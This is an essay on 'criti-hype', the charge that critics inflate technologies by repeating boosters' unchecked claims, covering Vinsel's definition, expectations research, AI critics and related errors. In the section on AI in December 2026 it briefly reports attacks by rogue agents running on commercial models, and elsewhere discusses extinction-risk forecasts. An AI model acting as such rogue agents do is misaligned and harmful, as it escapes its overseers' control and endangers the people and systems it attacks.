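# Criti-hype: how alarmist critics can inflate the technologies they oppose

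## Hype and the critics of AI

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes promoters' boasts about a technology at face value and recasts them as dangers. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people have accused both those who warn that AI could wipe out humanity and those who describe existing AI products as irresistible tools of persuasion or surveillance of criti-hype. To understand the accusation, one needs an account of what hype is and what effects it has, including when it is false.

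### What counts as hype

The present sense of "hype" comes from popular culture. In *Notes on Hype*, media scholar Powers (2012) follows the Oxford English Dictionary in tracing it to James Baldwin's 1962 novel *Another Country*, where a disillusioned character calls life "the biggest hype around". Powers defines hype as a state of anticipation that builds as promotion circulates and ends in a "crisis of value" when the promoted thing fails to deliver. The Black Kids, an indie band from Florida, went through this sequence in 2007. Within months of playing one small festival, the band had praise from the *New York Times* and a sold-out New York show, with only four recorded songs and no record contract. A writer at the music-industry blog Idolator soon demanded that the hype stop.

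The consultancy Gartner turned the same rise and fall into a chart, the "hype cycle", in which expectations climb to a peak, drop into a trough of disillusionment and settle on a plateau of productive use. The chart is popular with businesses, but Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon note in *Technology hypes* (2023) that it lacks empirical validation and that the technology scholar Arie Rip called it a "folk theory".

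*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks support from sound experiment or theory. Experimental support means results that other researchers can reproduce, that hold up outside the original experiment, and that the developers describe precisely. For example, a developer whose model scores well on a multiple-choice test may report the score, but announcing that the model understands language is hype. Because this definition depends on evidence rather than eventual collapse, people can identify hype before the disappointment arrives, and a reckless promise still counts as hype if it happens to come true.

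Hype is promotion that claims more for a technology, or claims it sooner, than the evidence supports. Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it was made. In 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said that self-driving was almost "a solved problem". The remark went beyond anything engineers had shown by then, and later progress with driverless cars does not change that. Likewise, a forecast can turn out wrong without having been hype if the people who made it had good grounds at the time.

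A technology's boosters, the promoters with money or reputation at stake in it, seldom use the word "hype", which is usually a reproach. Bareis and colleagues point out that people who call something hype are both describing a situation and urging others to hold back, wait and distrust. Calling something hype therefore means taking a side in an argument, and so does calling something criti-hype.

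### How expectations change what happens

Sociologists who study technological expectations think hype does more than mislead. Since 2002, the Expectations Network, a group of scholars from innovation studies, economics and sociology, has studied how promises about the future shape decisions in the present, whether or not the promises come true. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) quote the sociologist Harro van Lente, who holds that technological promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

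The founders of a new field have no product to sell, so they attract money from investors and governments by promising what the field will achieve. The money pays for staff, equipment and work that nobody would otherwise have done, and it makes the field look serious to the next round of recruits, funders and regulators. Borup and colleagues argued in 2006 that a promise makes its own fulfilment more likely by drawing in investment, talent and legitimacy. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of corporate authority and artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task that a person can), applies this argument to AI.

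The start-up Safe Superintelligence is a clear example. It launched in June 2024, promising to build a safe AI system with superhuman intelligence. By September, investors had put in over a billion dollars in cash, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). The following February, Fortune (2025) reported that the company still had no product ready for market. Axios attributed the size of the investment to the founders' records, especially that of Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI. A strong record gives investors a reason to believe a company's forecast, but the company still needs a forecast for them to believe.

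Expectations about AI can also affect regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that if AGI is inevitable and a rival country might build it first, regulation looks like a handicap and the companies building AGI look like national assets. Promises about AGI are also unusually hard to prove false, because the people making them can change both the date and the definition. Belsunces Gonçalves cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define achieving AGI as making at least $100 billion in profits, a benchmark that includes no measure of ability. The paper analyzes public statements, so it is better evidence of what company leaders told legislators and investors than of what legislators did as a result.

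But a promise cannot bring about just anything. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, by interviewing researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer seemed likely to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs, and a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Pharmaceutical companies invested, partly because transplants would create a market for drugs that suppress the immune system. Researchers then overcame the first form of rejection but met further immune barriers. By the time of the interviews, the patients' groups had lowered their hopes or shifted them to stem cells. Although the forecast failed, it had shaped the membership of a government advisory committee. A regulator explained that the committee had a transplant surgeon but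 no neurologists because everyone had expected the field to be about whole organs, although animal cells might also have been used to treat the brain.

The same interviews also help explain who believes such forecasts. Brown and Michael borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough". People who produce a piece of knowledge know how fragile it is, as do outsiders and competitors with reasons to reject it. Doubt is lowest among those in between, who use the knowledge without producing it. In their small sample, active laboratory researchers were the quickest to suspect that stem cells would repeat the disappointments of pig organs. Scientists raising money seem to be an exception because they speak with great confidence, but Brown and Michael argue that a scientist seeking investors has become a user of the research. A critic who learns about a technology from its launch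 announcements may be in a similar position, hearing the promises without seeing the failures in the laboratory.

Expectations can also be negative. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, observes that a technological future creates urgency whether it is presented as an opportunity or a threat. An alarming forecast may therefore attract attention and money to a field much as a hopeful one does.

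### Capability claims and value judgements

Statements about a technology often mix capability claims, about what it can do or will be able to do by some date, with value judgements about whether that is good or bad. The two need separate treatment because ordinary evidence, such as tests, sales and measurements, can settle a capability claim but not, by itself, a value judgement. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a capability is good or bad.

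A stock-market episode of February 2026 shows the two coming apart. Algorhythm Holdings, a firm that once sold karaoke machines for cars, said that its software let customers handle 300% to 400% more freight without adding staff, as TechRadar reported. The whole company was worth about $6 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'* (2026), its announcement sent an index of American trucking shares down 6.6%, and the large freight broker CH Robinson fell 15%. For Algorhythm the claim was good news and for owners of trucking shares it was terrible news, but the shareholders who sold in fright had no quarrel with the claim itself. They accepted the firm's account of its software and reversed the verdict. (Some presumably sold only because they expected others to.)

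Compare the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who in 2026 went after a forecast rather than its desirability. Some enthusiasts expect AI to make the world ten times richer in 15 years. Moll and Imas worked out, as Fortune (2026) reported in September, that this means growth of 16.6% a year, and that at such a rate the world would be a hundred times richer after 30 years. Moll then listed five things that would all have to go right:

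- automation would have to spread through the economy far faster than it ever has;
- people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap;
- demand would have to be large enough to absorb the extra output;
- no major AI-related cyber incident could derail trust and investment;
- AI would have to begin improving itself through automated research.

A different kind of critic might have said that tenfold growth would be a catastrophe because all of it would go to the owners of data centres. That critic would not have challenged the 16.6% figure, and anyone persuaded by the objection would believe in the growth.

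When a capability claim is true, critics can reasonably dispute only the value judgement, since the consequences are what they ought to discuss. But when the claim is doubtful and critics have not looked into it, they can share the advocates' mistake while appearing to disagree with them about everything. Bareis and colleagues describe a study by Neuwinger of debates over social experiments. It found that advocates and critics alike overstated the benefits and understated the risks, because both sides pictured the experiments as something like drug trials.

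AI's promoters sometimes raise the alarm themselves. In March 2026 a draft announcement leaked from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It described a forthcoming model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned, as Fortune (2026) reported, that such models would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. The passage works equally well as an advertisement and as a warning. Both rest on the same capability claim, which people can check by testing the model.

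### What AI can do in December 2026

Claims about AI have to be checked against current systems, and much of the writing on AI hype predates them. Thais, for example, cited tests in which language models did far worse than people at abstract puzzles and planning, and image generators failed to place objects correctly in relation to one another. Those findings fairly described models from 2023 and earlier, but they are no guide to the models of December 2026.

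The strongest AI systems now work as agents that plan tasks, use software tools and work for long stretches with little supervision. They are very good at programming, and can also find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Control of these systems has not kept pace with their abilities, and the September report in Fortune mentioned a series of attacks by rogue agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics who dismiss AI as a parlour trick are also making a claim about its capabilities, and that claim is poorly supported.

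But strength in one area, such as programming, proves little about another, such as changing how someone votes. Some products also fail for reasons that a better model would not fix. Thais discusses software that purports to read criminality or political affiliation from a person's face or voice. Raji and colleagues class this among "conceptually impossible tasks", because nothing causally connects the data to the answer.

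### Two groups of critics

The AI critics most relevant to the criti-hype debate fall roughly into two groups, which quarrelled openly in 2023. One group warns that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take power from it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that year for shutting down the development of advanced AI entirely. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for a pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, citing profound risks to society and humanity.

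AI-ethics critics focus mainly on harms from systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, deception and exploited labour. In the landmark 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial-recognition products and found gender and racial bias. Thais credits the study with pushing the companies to improve. The study also incidentally tested a capability claim, since the vendors were selling the products as accurate.

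Critics who study AI's present harms can think the technology is powerful, as those who fear extinction do. In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton described two camps, one holding that AI is "real and dangerous" and another that it is "fake and it sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, responded with a longer list of sceptics, including cognitive scientists, linguists, artists and teachers, and argued that the second description fits hardly any of them. Riley is a sceptic himself and offers the list as a personal impression, but his example of teachers supports the argument regardless. They worry that pupils will let AI do their thinking for them, and they would have no reason to worry if the technology were fake.

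Some people belong to both groups, since a person can oppose biased facial recognition today and also fear a loss of control over AI later. Others belong to neither, including several of the cognitive scientists on Riley's list. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, for example, disagrees with the boosters about what language models can do. The psychologist Gary Marcus is harder to place. At a US Senate hearing on AI regulation in May 2023, he told senators that AGI was not close, "despite all of the media hype".

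Critics and campaigners may also depend on the hype they distrust. Bareis and colleagues summarise interviews by Züger and colleagues with people who build AI for the public interest. The interviewees criticised AI hype and worried that funding that came with it would prove unreliable, but they acknowledged that the hype had also brought them support.

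## What criti-hype means

Lee Vinsel is an associate professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. He and Andrew Russell wrote *The Innovation Delusion*, about how an obsession with the new disrupts more important work, and founded a research network called The Maintainers, according to Places Journal's *Lee Vinsel*. A similar complaint is behind "criti-hype". Vinsel thinks critics of technology, like its promoters, focus too much on whatever is newest and too little on what people actually use.

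### The original definition

Vinsel introduced the word in a post of February 2021, for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Doug Belshaw's blog reproduces the main passage in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. In it Vinsel starts with the boosters: entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and the press offices of start-ups, who announce that AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering or cryptocurrencies will soon transform society. Boosters dwell on the benefits. The critics Vinsel has in mind keep the picture of extraordinary change and dwell on the risks, as if they took start-ups' press releases and covered them "with hellscapes". (Vinsel also considered "hype-o-crit", a meaner name but often a more accurate one.)

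In this definition, critics feed on hype when they get something from it, such as a subject, a headline or a grant, and they feed it when they add their voice to those already telling the public how powerful the technology is.

Vinsel criticized journalists, fringe writers and, above all, academics. Vinsel argues that since at least the 1990s, public and private funders have paid university researchers to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another. Many of these researchers, though not all, repeated or exaggerated the industry's most dramatic promises. They had an incentive to do so, since few funders will pay to study the consequences of a technology they expect to fail. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* reports that Vinsel's examples included Shoshana Zuboff, the theorist of "surveillance capitalism".

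### What Vinsel said later

ChatGPT's success brought Vinsel back to the subject. In April 2023, Jeremy Hsu quoted Vinsel in New Scientist as saying that bubbles produce both excitement and fear, "but they are bad information environments". The blog post *Technology bubbles create a lot of emotional energy* (2023) reproduces the passage. Hsu linked the problem to secrecy. OpenAI had declined to explain how GPT-4 worked, citing competition and safety, and outsiders who cannot examine a system have trouble judging what it can do.

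That summer Vinsel made the same comparison for managers who were deciding whether to buy AI tools, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, though the article does not use the word "criti-hype". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had claimed that AI would eclipse the agricultural revolution, the industrial revolution and the internet put together. The Future of Life Institute, in its letter asking for a pause, was more pessimistic but expected a similarly huge impact. Vinsel thought that boosters and critics alike were promoting "feverish visions of the future", far from what businesses could reliably do with the tools of the time.

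The article also examines a Wall Street Journal story headlined "Generative AI Is Already Changing White-Collar Work as We Know It". Vinsel found no real evidence of changed workplaces in it, only business leaders' speculation. Like other reports of doom for workers, the story cited a summary of a paper in which researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania tried to predict how many jobs AI would affect. A prediction written partly by staff of a company promoting AI was thus used to support a story about changes already under way. The paper relied on the same US government database as a 2016 study that had predicted mass automation by 2030, and Vinsel saw little sign of that coming true.

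Vinsel advised managers to ask "What is the evidence?" before "What are the implications?", and to be especially careful with consultancies, vendors and industry analysts. That advice has held up better than the article's scepticism about forecasts. A poor record of past predictions is a reason for caution, but it cannot show that a particular prediction is false. By June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, the kind of change in white-collar work that the Journal had announced too early.

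In an April 2024 essay, Vinsel criticised academics who denounce the harms of technology and then study "barely existing" products. Vinsel argued that researchers who care about suffering should start with people who are suffering now and work back to whatever technology is involved. The education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises the essay in *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology.

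Not all criticism of technology is criti-hype. In a later essay quoted in Petit Fours' *On curiosity, critical affects, and AIxHealth* (2025), Vinsel calls criticism of social media's harmful effects "fine and welcome", provided that "it starts from a realistic picture of the way the world is". Getting that picture means finding out why people use a technology. In *'Be Curious, Not judgmental' or What AI Critics Get Wrong!*, Johnson concludes from Vinsel's essay that critics who are quick to judge tend to treat the technology as the sole cause of a problem, and so overstate its power.

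### Four conditions

Vinsel's statements imply four conditions. A piece of criticism is criti-hype when:

1. the critic borrows a capability claim from boosters;
2. the critic does not check the claim;
3. the claim is an exaggeration, going further than the evidence supports or promising results sooner;
4. the claim gains force because the critic repeats it.

All four must hold, because criticism that meets only some of them has a different fault or no fault at all.

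Criti-hype differs from other mistakes by critics in that the critic borrows the claim from a booster. To prove the borrowing, an accuser has to find a booster who made the claim earlier and connect the critic to that booster. A citation of a press release would be enough, and a series of identical figures or a warning published a day or two after an announcement might be. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, since a critic and a company may have read the same research. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, gives an example of a thorough search, using company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and New York Times articles to reconstruct how chatbots became objects of hype. Sorting such records by date can show who made a claim first and who picked it up.

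Vinsel asks critics to look for evidence. Those who have done so usually cite test results, field studies and sales figures, rather than only announcements and other people's articles. Checking also means finding out whether anyone uses the product. Selwyn admits being tempted to join in criticism of classroom emotion detectors and brainwave-reading headbands without asking how widely schools use them. Selwyn's answer is "hardly at all".

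Outsiders sometimes cannot check a company's claims about a model, but a critic without access to it can at least say so. In 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but withheld it from the general public. The commentator Rob Wiblin reasoned that a release would probably have pushed the company's annual rate of revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects that Wiblin gave no source for the figure and never considered that Anthropic might be building excitement before selling shares to the public. The missing source is a failure to check. The company's possible motive is a reason to check harder, but a company can want publicity and still describe its model accurately.

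The definition of criti-hype has to require exaggeration, or it would cover anyone who warned about a truly powerful technology. The accuser therefore has to show that the warning is exaggerated. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* defines AI hype as a promise that the tool cannot fulfill, so calling a claim hype is itself a claim about what the tool can do, and it can be wrong. UMBAU's essay, for example, dismisses the central claim of the 2023 pause letter as nonsense because ChatGPT is a text generator with no consciousness and no idea what it is doing. But a system's lack of consciousness tells us little about whether it can write software or break into a computer. To show exaggeration, UMBAU would have needed evidence about what such systems could do and how fast they were improving.

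Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, rejects the idea that the problem with hype is inaccuracy. Green argues that hype does harm through "entrenchment", in which power and resources concentrate in the AI industry, AI spreads rapidly across sectors, and the public loses its say over where the technology goes. Teaching people more about AI would not fix this, so Green recommends undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and building collective power to pursue alternatives. On this account, a true boast could do as much damage as a false one. Critics therefore have good reason to ask who gains when they repeat a claim, but they need to keep that question separate from whether the claim is true. If accuracy made no difference to the charge of criti-hype, a critic who correctly reported a real danger would be as guilty as one who repeated an imaginary one.

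The remaining condition, that repetition strengthens the claim, is the hardest to prove. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) holds that news articles and viral posts containing exaggerated claims "actively generate hype" as well as reporting on a product. In Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, a speaker distinguishes people who trigger hype from people who amplify it, such as a journalist who repeats a big statement by Altman to win clicks. Both sources describe a mechanism but do not measure how many people come to believe a claim because of it. Wide circulation is some evidence, but an investor, customer or legislator who accepted the claim on the critic's word would be better evidence.

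*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot work as advertised, gives an example of how this might happen with emotion AI, software that supposedly detects what people feel. A campaign that attacks one alarming use of the software, on the assumption that it works, confirms the manufacturers' main selling point. The manufacturers can then sell more of it for uses the campaign didn't attack, such as hiring. The argument is plausible, though it rests on reasoning rather than sales records. A campaign might also frighten customers away, but it would still have strengthened belief in the product's power, which is all that this condition requires.

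### Hard cases

Critics sometimes repeat a boast that proves true. Anthropic said it was keeping Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and that the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign", as Cal Newport's blog recounts in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Friedman took the claim from a booster and gave it a much larger audience. But the strongest AI systems really can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so that part of the warning is not exaggerated and therefore not criti-hype, even if Friedman only took Anthropic's word for it. Friedman also wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving ahead of expectations, which is a far bigger claim and needs its own evidence.

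Whether a warning counts as criti-hype also depends on when the critic made it. Anyone who believed Musk's 2015 remark about self-driving and warned that lorry drivers would be out of work within a year or two was spreading criti-hype, whatever driverless vehicles can do today. Once there is good evidence for a claim, critics can repeat it without spreading criti-hype.

Other critics exaggerate without any help from industry. Tech Policy Press' *Future Fatigue* describes an extreme form of anti-AI hype and suggests that it and the industry's own hype may both arise because people have stopped believing that democratic politics can achieve anything worthwhile. Such despair can lead critics to make wild claims that no company has made. A campaigner might announce, for example, that chatbots read users' thoughts through the screen. This false, unchecked claim may well spread and add to the hype,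 but it isn't criti-hype, because the campaigner did not take it from industry. If a start-up later boasted of such a product and other critics believed the start-up, those critics would be producing criti-hype.

A more cautious writer makes only conditional claims. An ethicist might argue that if emotion AI could read feelings reliably, employers should not be allowed to use it in interviews. This doesn't exaggerate what the software can do, and planning for something that may happen is often sensible. But the "if" is easily lost. A headline writer may drop it, or the ethicist may go on to demand money and laws that are justified only if the software already works. A useful check is to suppose that the technology fails and see which recommendations still make sense. A rule against judging job applicants by their faces still would, because software that guesses wrongly also harms people.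 An urgent programme to defend the public against perfect mind-reading software would have no purpose, so a writer who asks for one is assuming that the technology works.

A critic who checks a claim about a technology and finds it sound can warn about that technology without engaging in criti-hype. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial facial recognition and found bias. If the products had passed, the two researchers could have used their own measurements to warn about surveillance by software that works. Boosters might have been delighted to quote them, and Green would want to know who benefited, but the warning would not have been criti-hype. Critics can also cite someone else's competent test, as long as it matches the warning. A good score at identifying faces in clear photographs is weak evidence that software can pick one person out of a crowd at night, and no evidence that it can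 read that person's intentions.

A company that warns about its own product, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is making the claim itself, not borrowing it from others. Its warning is a disclosure if it is accurate, or ordinary hype with a frightening message if it goes beyond the evidence. Either way, criti-hype in Vinsel's sense can begin only when someone else, such as a columnist, takes up the claim.

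Employees are harder to classify. A researcher who has seen internal test results may have better evidence than any outsider, while one who only repeats the chief executive's forecast is borrowing it like anybody else. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026) replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Sincerity also doesn't determine whether a warning is criti-hype, because none of the four conditions concerns motive.

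### From outside critics to insiders

People began to stretch the word soon after ChatGPT appeared. In February 2023 LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Vinsel's piece and described criti-hype as academic and other work that magnifies a new technology's "imagined dangers" while mirroring its advocates' hype. He kept the original target, but he was a senior industry figure using the word against the industry's critics. The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of the industry, tagged a post on AI hype with the word the following month. UMBAU then applied it to press coverage of the pause letter. The journalists were passing on a warning rather than an advertisement, and the letter's signatories included technology figures such as Musk.

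Others apply the term to the people who profit from a claim rather than the people who repeat it. House of Ethics quotes Vinsel's definition but calls criti-hype a "business practice and cash generating model". Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, September 2026) uses the word for an industry's claim that its own product could wipe out humanity.

The change in meaning is complete in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), first published on 8 October on the website of Pull The Plug, a movement that campaigns against the harms of AI. The freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". The main examples are Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at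 about 10%. Jones accuses technology leaders of making frightening predictions to win free publicity, and journalists of repeating the round numbers without asking for evidence. Jones argues that the public therefore cannot tell warnings of a real catastrophe from publicity for a coming share sale.

The journalists in this story come closest to criti-hype in Vinsel's sense, because they heard a claim from inside the industry and passed it on with alarm without testing it. For Coxon and Hubinger to qualify, they would have to have borrowed their claims too, which is hard to argue about people who worked on the technology themselves. Jones avoids this problem by redefining criti-hype as self-criticism, but saying that people use a warning *to promote* their technology requires evidence of their purpose, and a reporter's credulity doesn't provide it. Even writers who share Jones's suspicion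 don't go that far. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio leaves intention open.

Vinsel and Jones also propose different remedies. Vinsel wanted critics to study technologies in use and to demand evidence before discussing implications. Jones wants reporters to scrutinise the companies, and the companies to reveal more about their data and how their models work. Both requests are reasonable, and greater openness would help critics check claims.

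But the newer meaning makes it easier to dismiss a warning because of who gave it. Jones supports the charge with a list of failed predictions, including Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse. Other people's forecasts about other technologies have little bearing on whether Hubinger is right.

Jones also says that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design better successors, which would then design better ones still. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) mentions an Anthropic report from that June, "When A.I. Builds Itself", on whether AI might be moving closer to this ability. A company's report about its own prospects deserves suspicion. Still, Claude does a large share of Anthropic's programming, which is evidence that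 AI already contributes to making AI, even though it does not show that the process can run without people. Jones could reasonably have said that there is not enough evidence, but it is an exaggeration to say that there is none.

In the same article, Jones calls the existential threat from AI "very real" and gives the examples of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. These are also claims about what AI could do, and Jones offers no evidence for them. AI companies have made similar claims.

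## How criti-hype differs from moral panic and other errors

Critics of technology can also go wrong by worrying about distant problems, mistaking a hypothesis for a fact, panicking, or treating many different machines as one. Each of these mistakes can occur with or without criti-hype.

### Wishful worries

In 2019 the historian of technology David C. Brock wrote about "wishful worries", which he defined as "problems that it would be nice to have" and contrasted with "the actual agonies of the present". Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders quote the definition in *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023). Course notes by SuperHi reproduce three of Brock's examples: how large a basic income should be once robots do all the work, how people will fight boredom when they live far longer, and what ethical dilemmas will arise when neurotechnology has turned some of us into superheroes. Each of these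 problems would arise only if the technology succeeded.

Brock's complaint is mostly about priorities, and a person can have a wishful worry without being wrong about any fact. Suppose a philosopher reads a novel about people who live for a thousand years and writes a paper on whether they would get bored. That is a wishful worry but not criti-hype, because the philosopher didn't repeat a biotechnology company's claims or predict that people would live that long.

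The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the phrase a little differently in The Technium's *Wishful Worries* (2022), where the inventors are the ones wishing. Start-ups advertise a more advanced product than they have, and critics then worry about the advertised version. This is much closer to criti-hype because it concerns where critics get their picture of the technology. Kelly's example is human cloning, whose ethics academics study at length although there are no human clones. He thinks people should imagine harms in advance, and objects only when they write laws without evidence that anyone has been hurt.

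Whether the label fits the fear of extinction depends on which of its two meanings is used. Schneier and Sanders apply Brock's phrase to the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, but extinction is not a problem that it would be nice to have. Kelly's version fits better, because AI companies do hope to build the superhuman systems that frighten people. In Kelly's sense, though, the label shows only that inventors and worriers agree about what someone might build, and both could be right.

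A worry can also stop being wishful. Kelly wrote in 2022 that no one anywhere had been fired because of AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that employers in the United States cited AI as the reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. Some of those employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Even so, researchers can now investigate what happened to actual workers, which they could not do when the worry was only about the future.

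### When an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) described how ethicists lost sight of the "if" when debating nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of molecules) and its use to enhance human beings. They begin a sentence with a technology that might be possible and end it with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end, what looked improbable is treated as inevitable, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

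Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. One can reasonably say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some advocates shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, which leaves out the question of whether the research can succeed and turns a thought experiment into a demand for support. Nordmann quotes the life-extension campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. De Grey was promoting the technology, so his argument is a case of "if and then" without criti-hype.

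Nordmann contrasts this with the claim that if current warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People responded by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and whether anyone could stop it, rather than by developing an ethics for life in a submerged country. Speculative ethics leaves out these questions about the "if".

Forecasters often hide the gap by extending a trend. Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. The participants had not explained why progress should continue at that rate.

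Nordmann blames opponents of enhancement as much as its supporters. In his view, debating whether to welcome or resist a technological future makes that future more credible, so the participants are "future friendly" even when they reject it with moral outrage. He repeated the argument two years later with Arie Rip, who called the hype cycle a folk theory. Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009) summarises their commentary as saying that ethicists tend to play along with promoters' grand visions when they should question them. This is very close to Vinsel's idea, but the critics Vinsel describes take their claims from boosters, while an ethicist can make Nordmann's mistake with a technology that nobody is selling.

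Demanding evidence for the "if" is sound, but Nordmann sometimes treated a lack of evidence as a reason to set a possibility aside. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could turn out false. Nordmann thought Bostrom was moving from "we can't be sure it is impossible" to "we should take it seriously". Bostrom's caution has aged better, since a planner who had ruled out today's AI agents in 2007 would have been badly prepared. Preparing for an unlikely event can also make sense if it would be terrible enough. The "if" should stay, ideally with a probability attached, but it need not be likely before anyone discusses the "then".

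### Moral panic

In a moral panic, public outrage about some group, person or condition far exceeds the harm done. The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the classic account in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which dealt with the alarm over mods and rockers, two British youth subcultures. Luccioni and LaCroix summarise the stages that Cohen identified:

1. A fairly minor or local incident attracts the mass media, which exaggerate it.
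2. Politicians and other public figures, known as "moral entrepreneurs", condemn the behaviour as a threat to society's values.
3. Accredited experts give warnings and propose solutions.
4. Institutions respond with punishments, more surveillance or new laws, which often remain after the panic has passed.

The people blamed in a moral panic become "folk devils". They usually belong to a marginal group, and anger at them distracts the public from whatever first made it anxious.

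The panic over mods and rockers was not criti-hype, since nobody was promoting a technology. Panics about technology can lack criti-hype too. Luccioni and LaCroix mention the alarm over teenagers' "sexting", which overshadowed questions of privacy, consent and criminalisation. Phones really could send sexual messages, so the alarmed adults had not fallen for an exaggerated claim about phones. ConnectSafely's *They Built What?!* gives an older example, the sewing machine of the 1840s. Some people feared that it would put seamstresses out of work, and others that women with their own wages would upset marriage and family life. People who feared women's independence could be entirely right about what the machine did. (Whether this was a moral panic in Cohen's sense depends on whether it went through his stages. In everyday use the phrase often means any widespread fear that the speaker thinks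 is silly.)

Criti-hype does not require outrage. A researcher can meet all four of its conditions by calmly copying a start-up's forecast into a grant application.

The two accusations also require different evidence. To show that a reaction is a moral panic, one has to compare the reaction with the harm. Luccioni and LaCroix do this for AI companions, citing research that found early fears about social isolation were often exaggerated. To show criti-hype, one has to examine where a claim about a technology's capabilities came from and whether it is true.

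### Reification

Reifying AI means treating a loose collection of products, people and decisions as one thing that acts by itself. Someone who says "AI took my job" is doing this, because a manager took the job away, perhaps after buying a particular company's program.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology, argued in 2023 that AI's critics also take its "thingness" for granted. Debates about whether AI is dangerous, biased or overrated make it seem more solid, because everyone involved assumes there is an "it" to argue about. Suchman wanted critics to examine particular techniques, where organisations use them and what effects they have. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), which builds partly on Suchman's work, argues that common stories about AI shape how people negotiate over technology, and so eventually have material consequences for universities, civil society and politics.

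Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, and LaCroix, a philosopher, give a more detailed account of what is wrong with the word. They distinguish three problems:

- **Reference.** Speakers use "AI" for a method, a model, an app, a network of data centres or an imagined superintelligence, and often switch between them without notice.
- **Concept.** There is no agreed test for what qualifies. South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI in law by its imitation of human thinking, while the European Union and the United States emphasise autonomy and the ability to make predictions and decisions.
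- **Ontology.** There may be no single kind of technology behind the word, only a category that history, institutions and marketing hold together.

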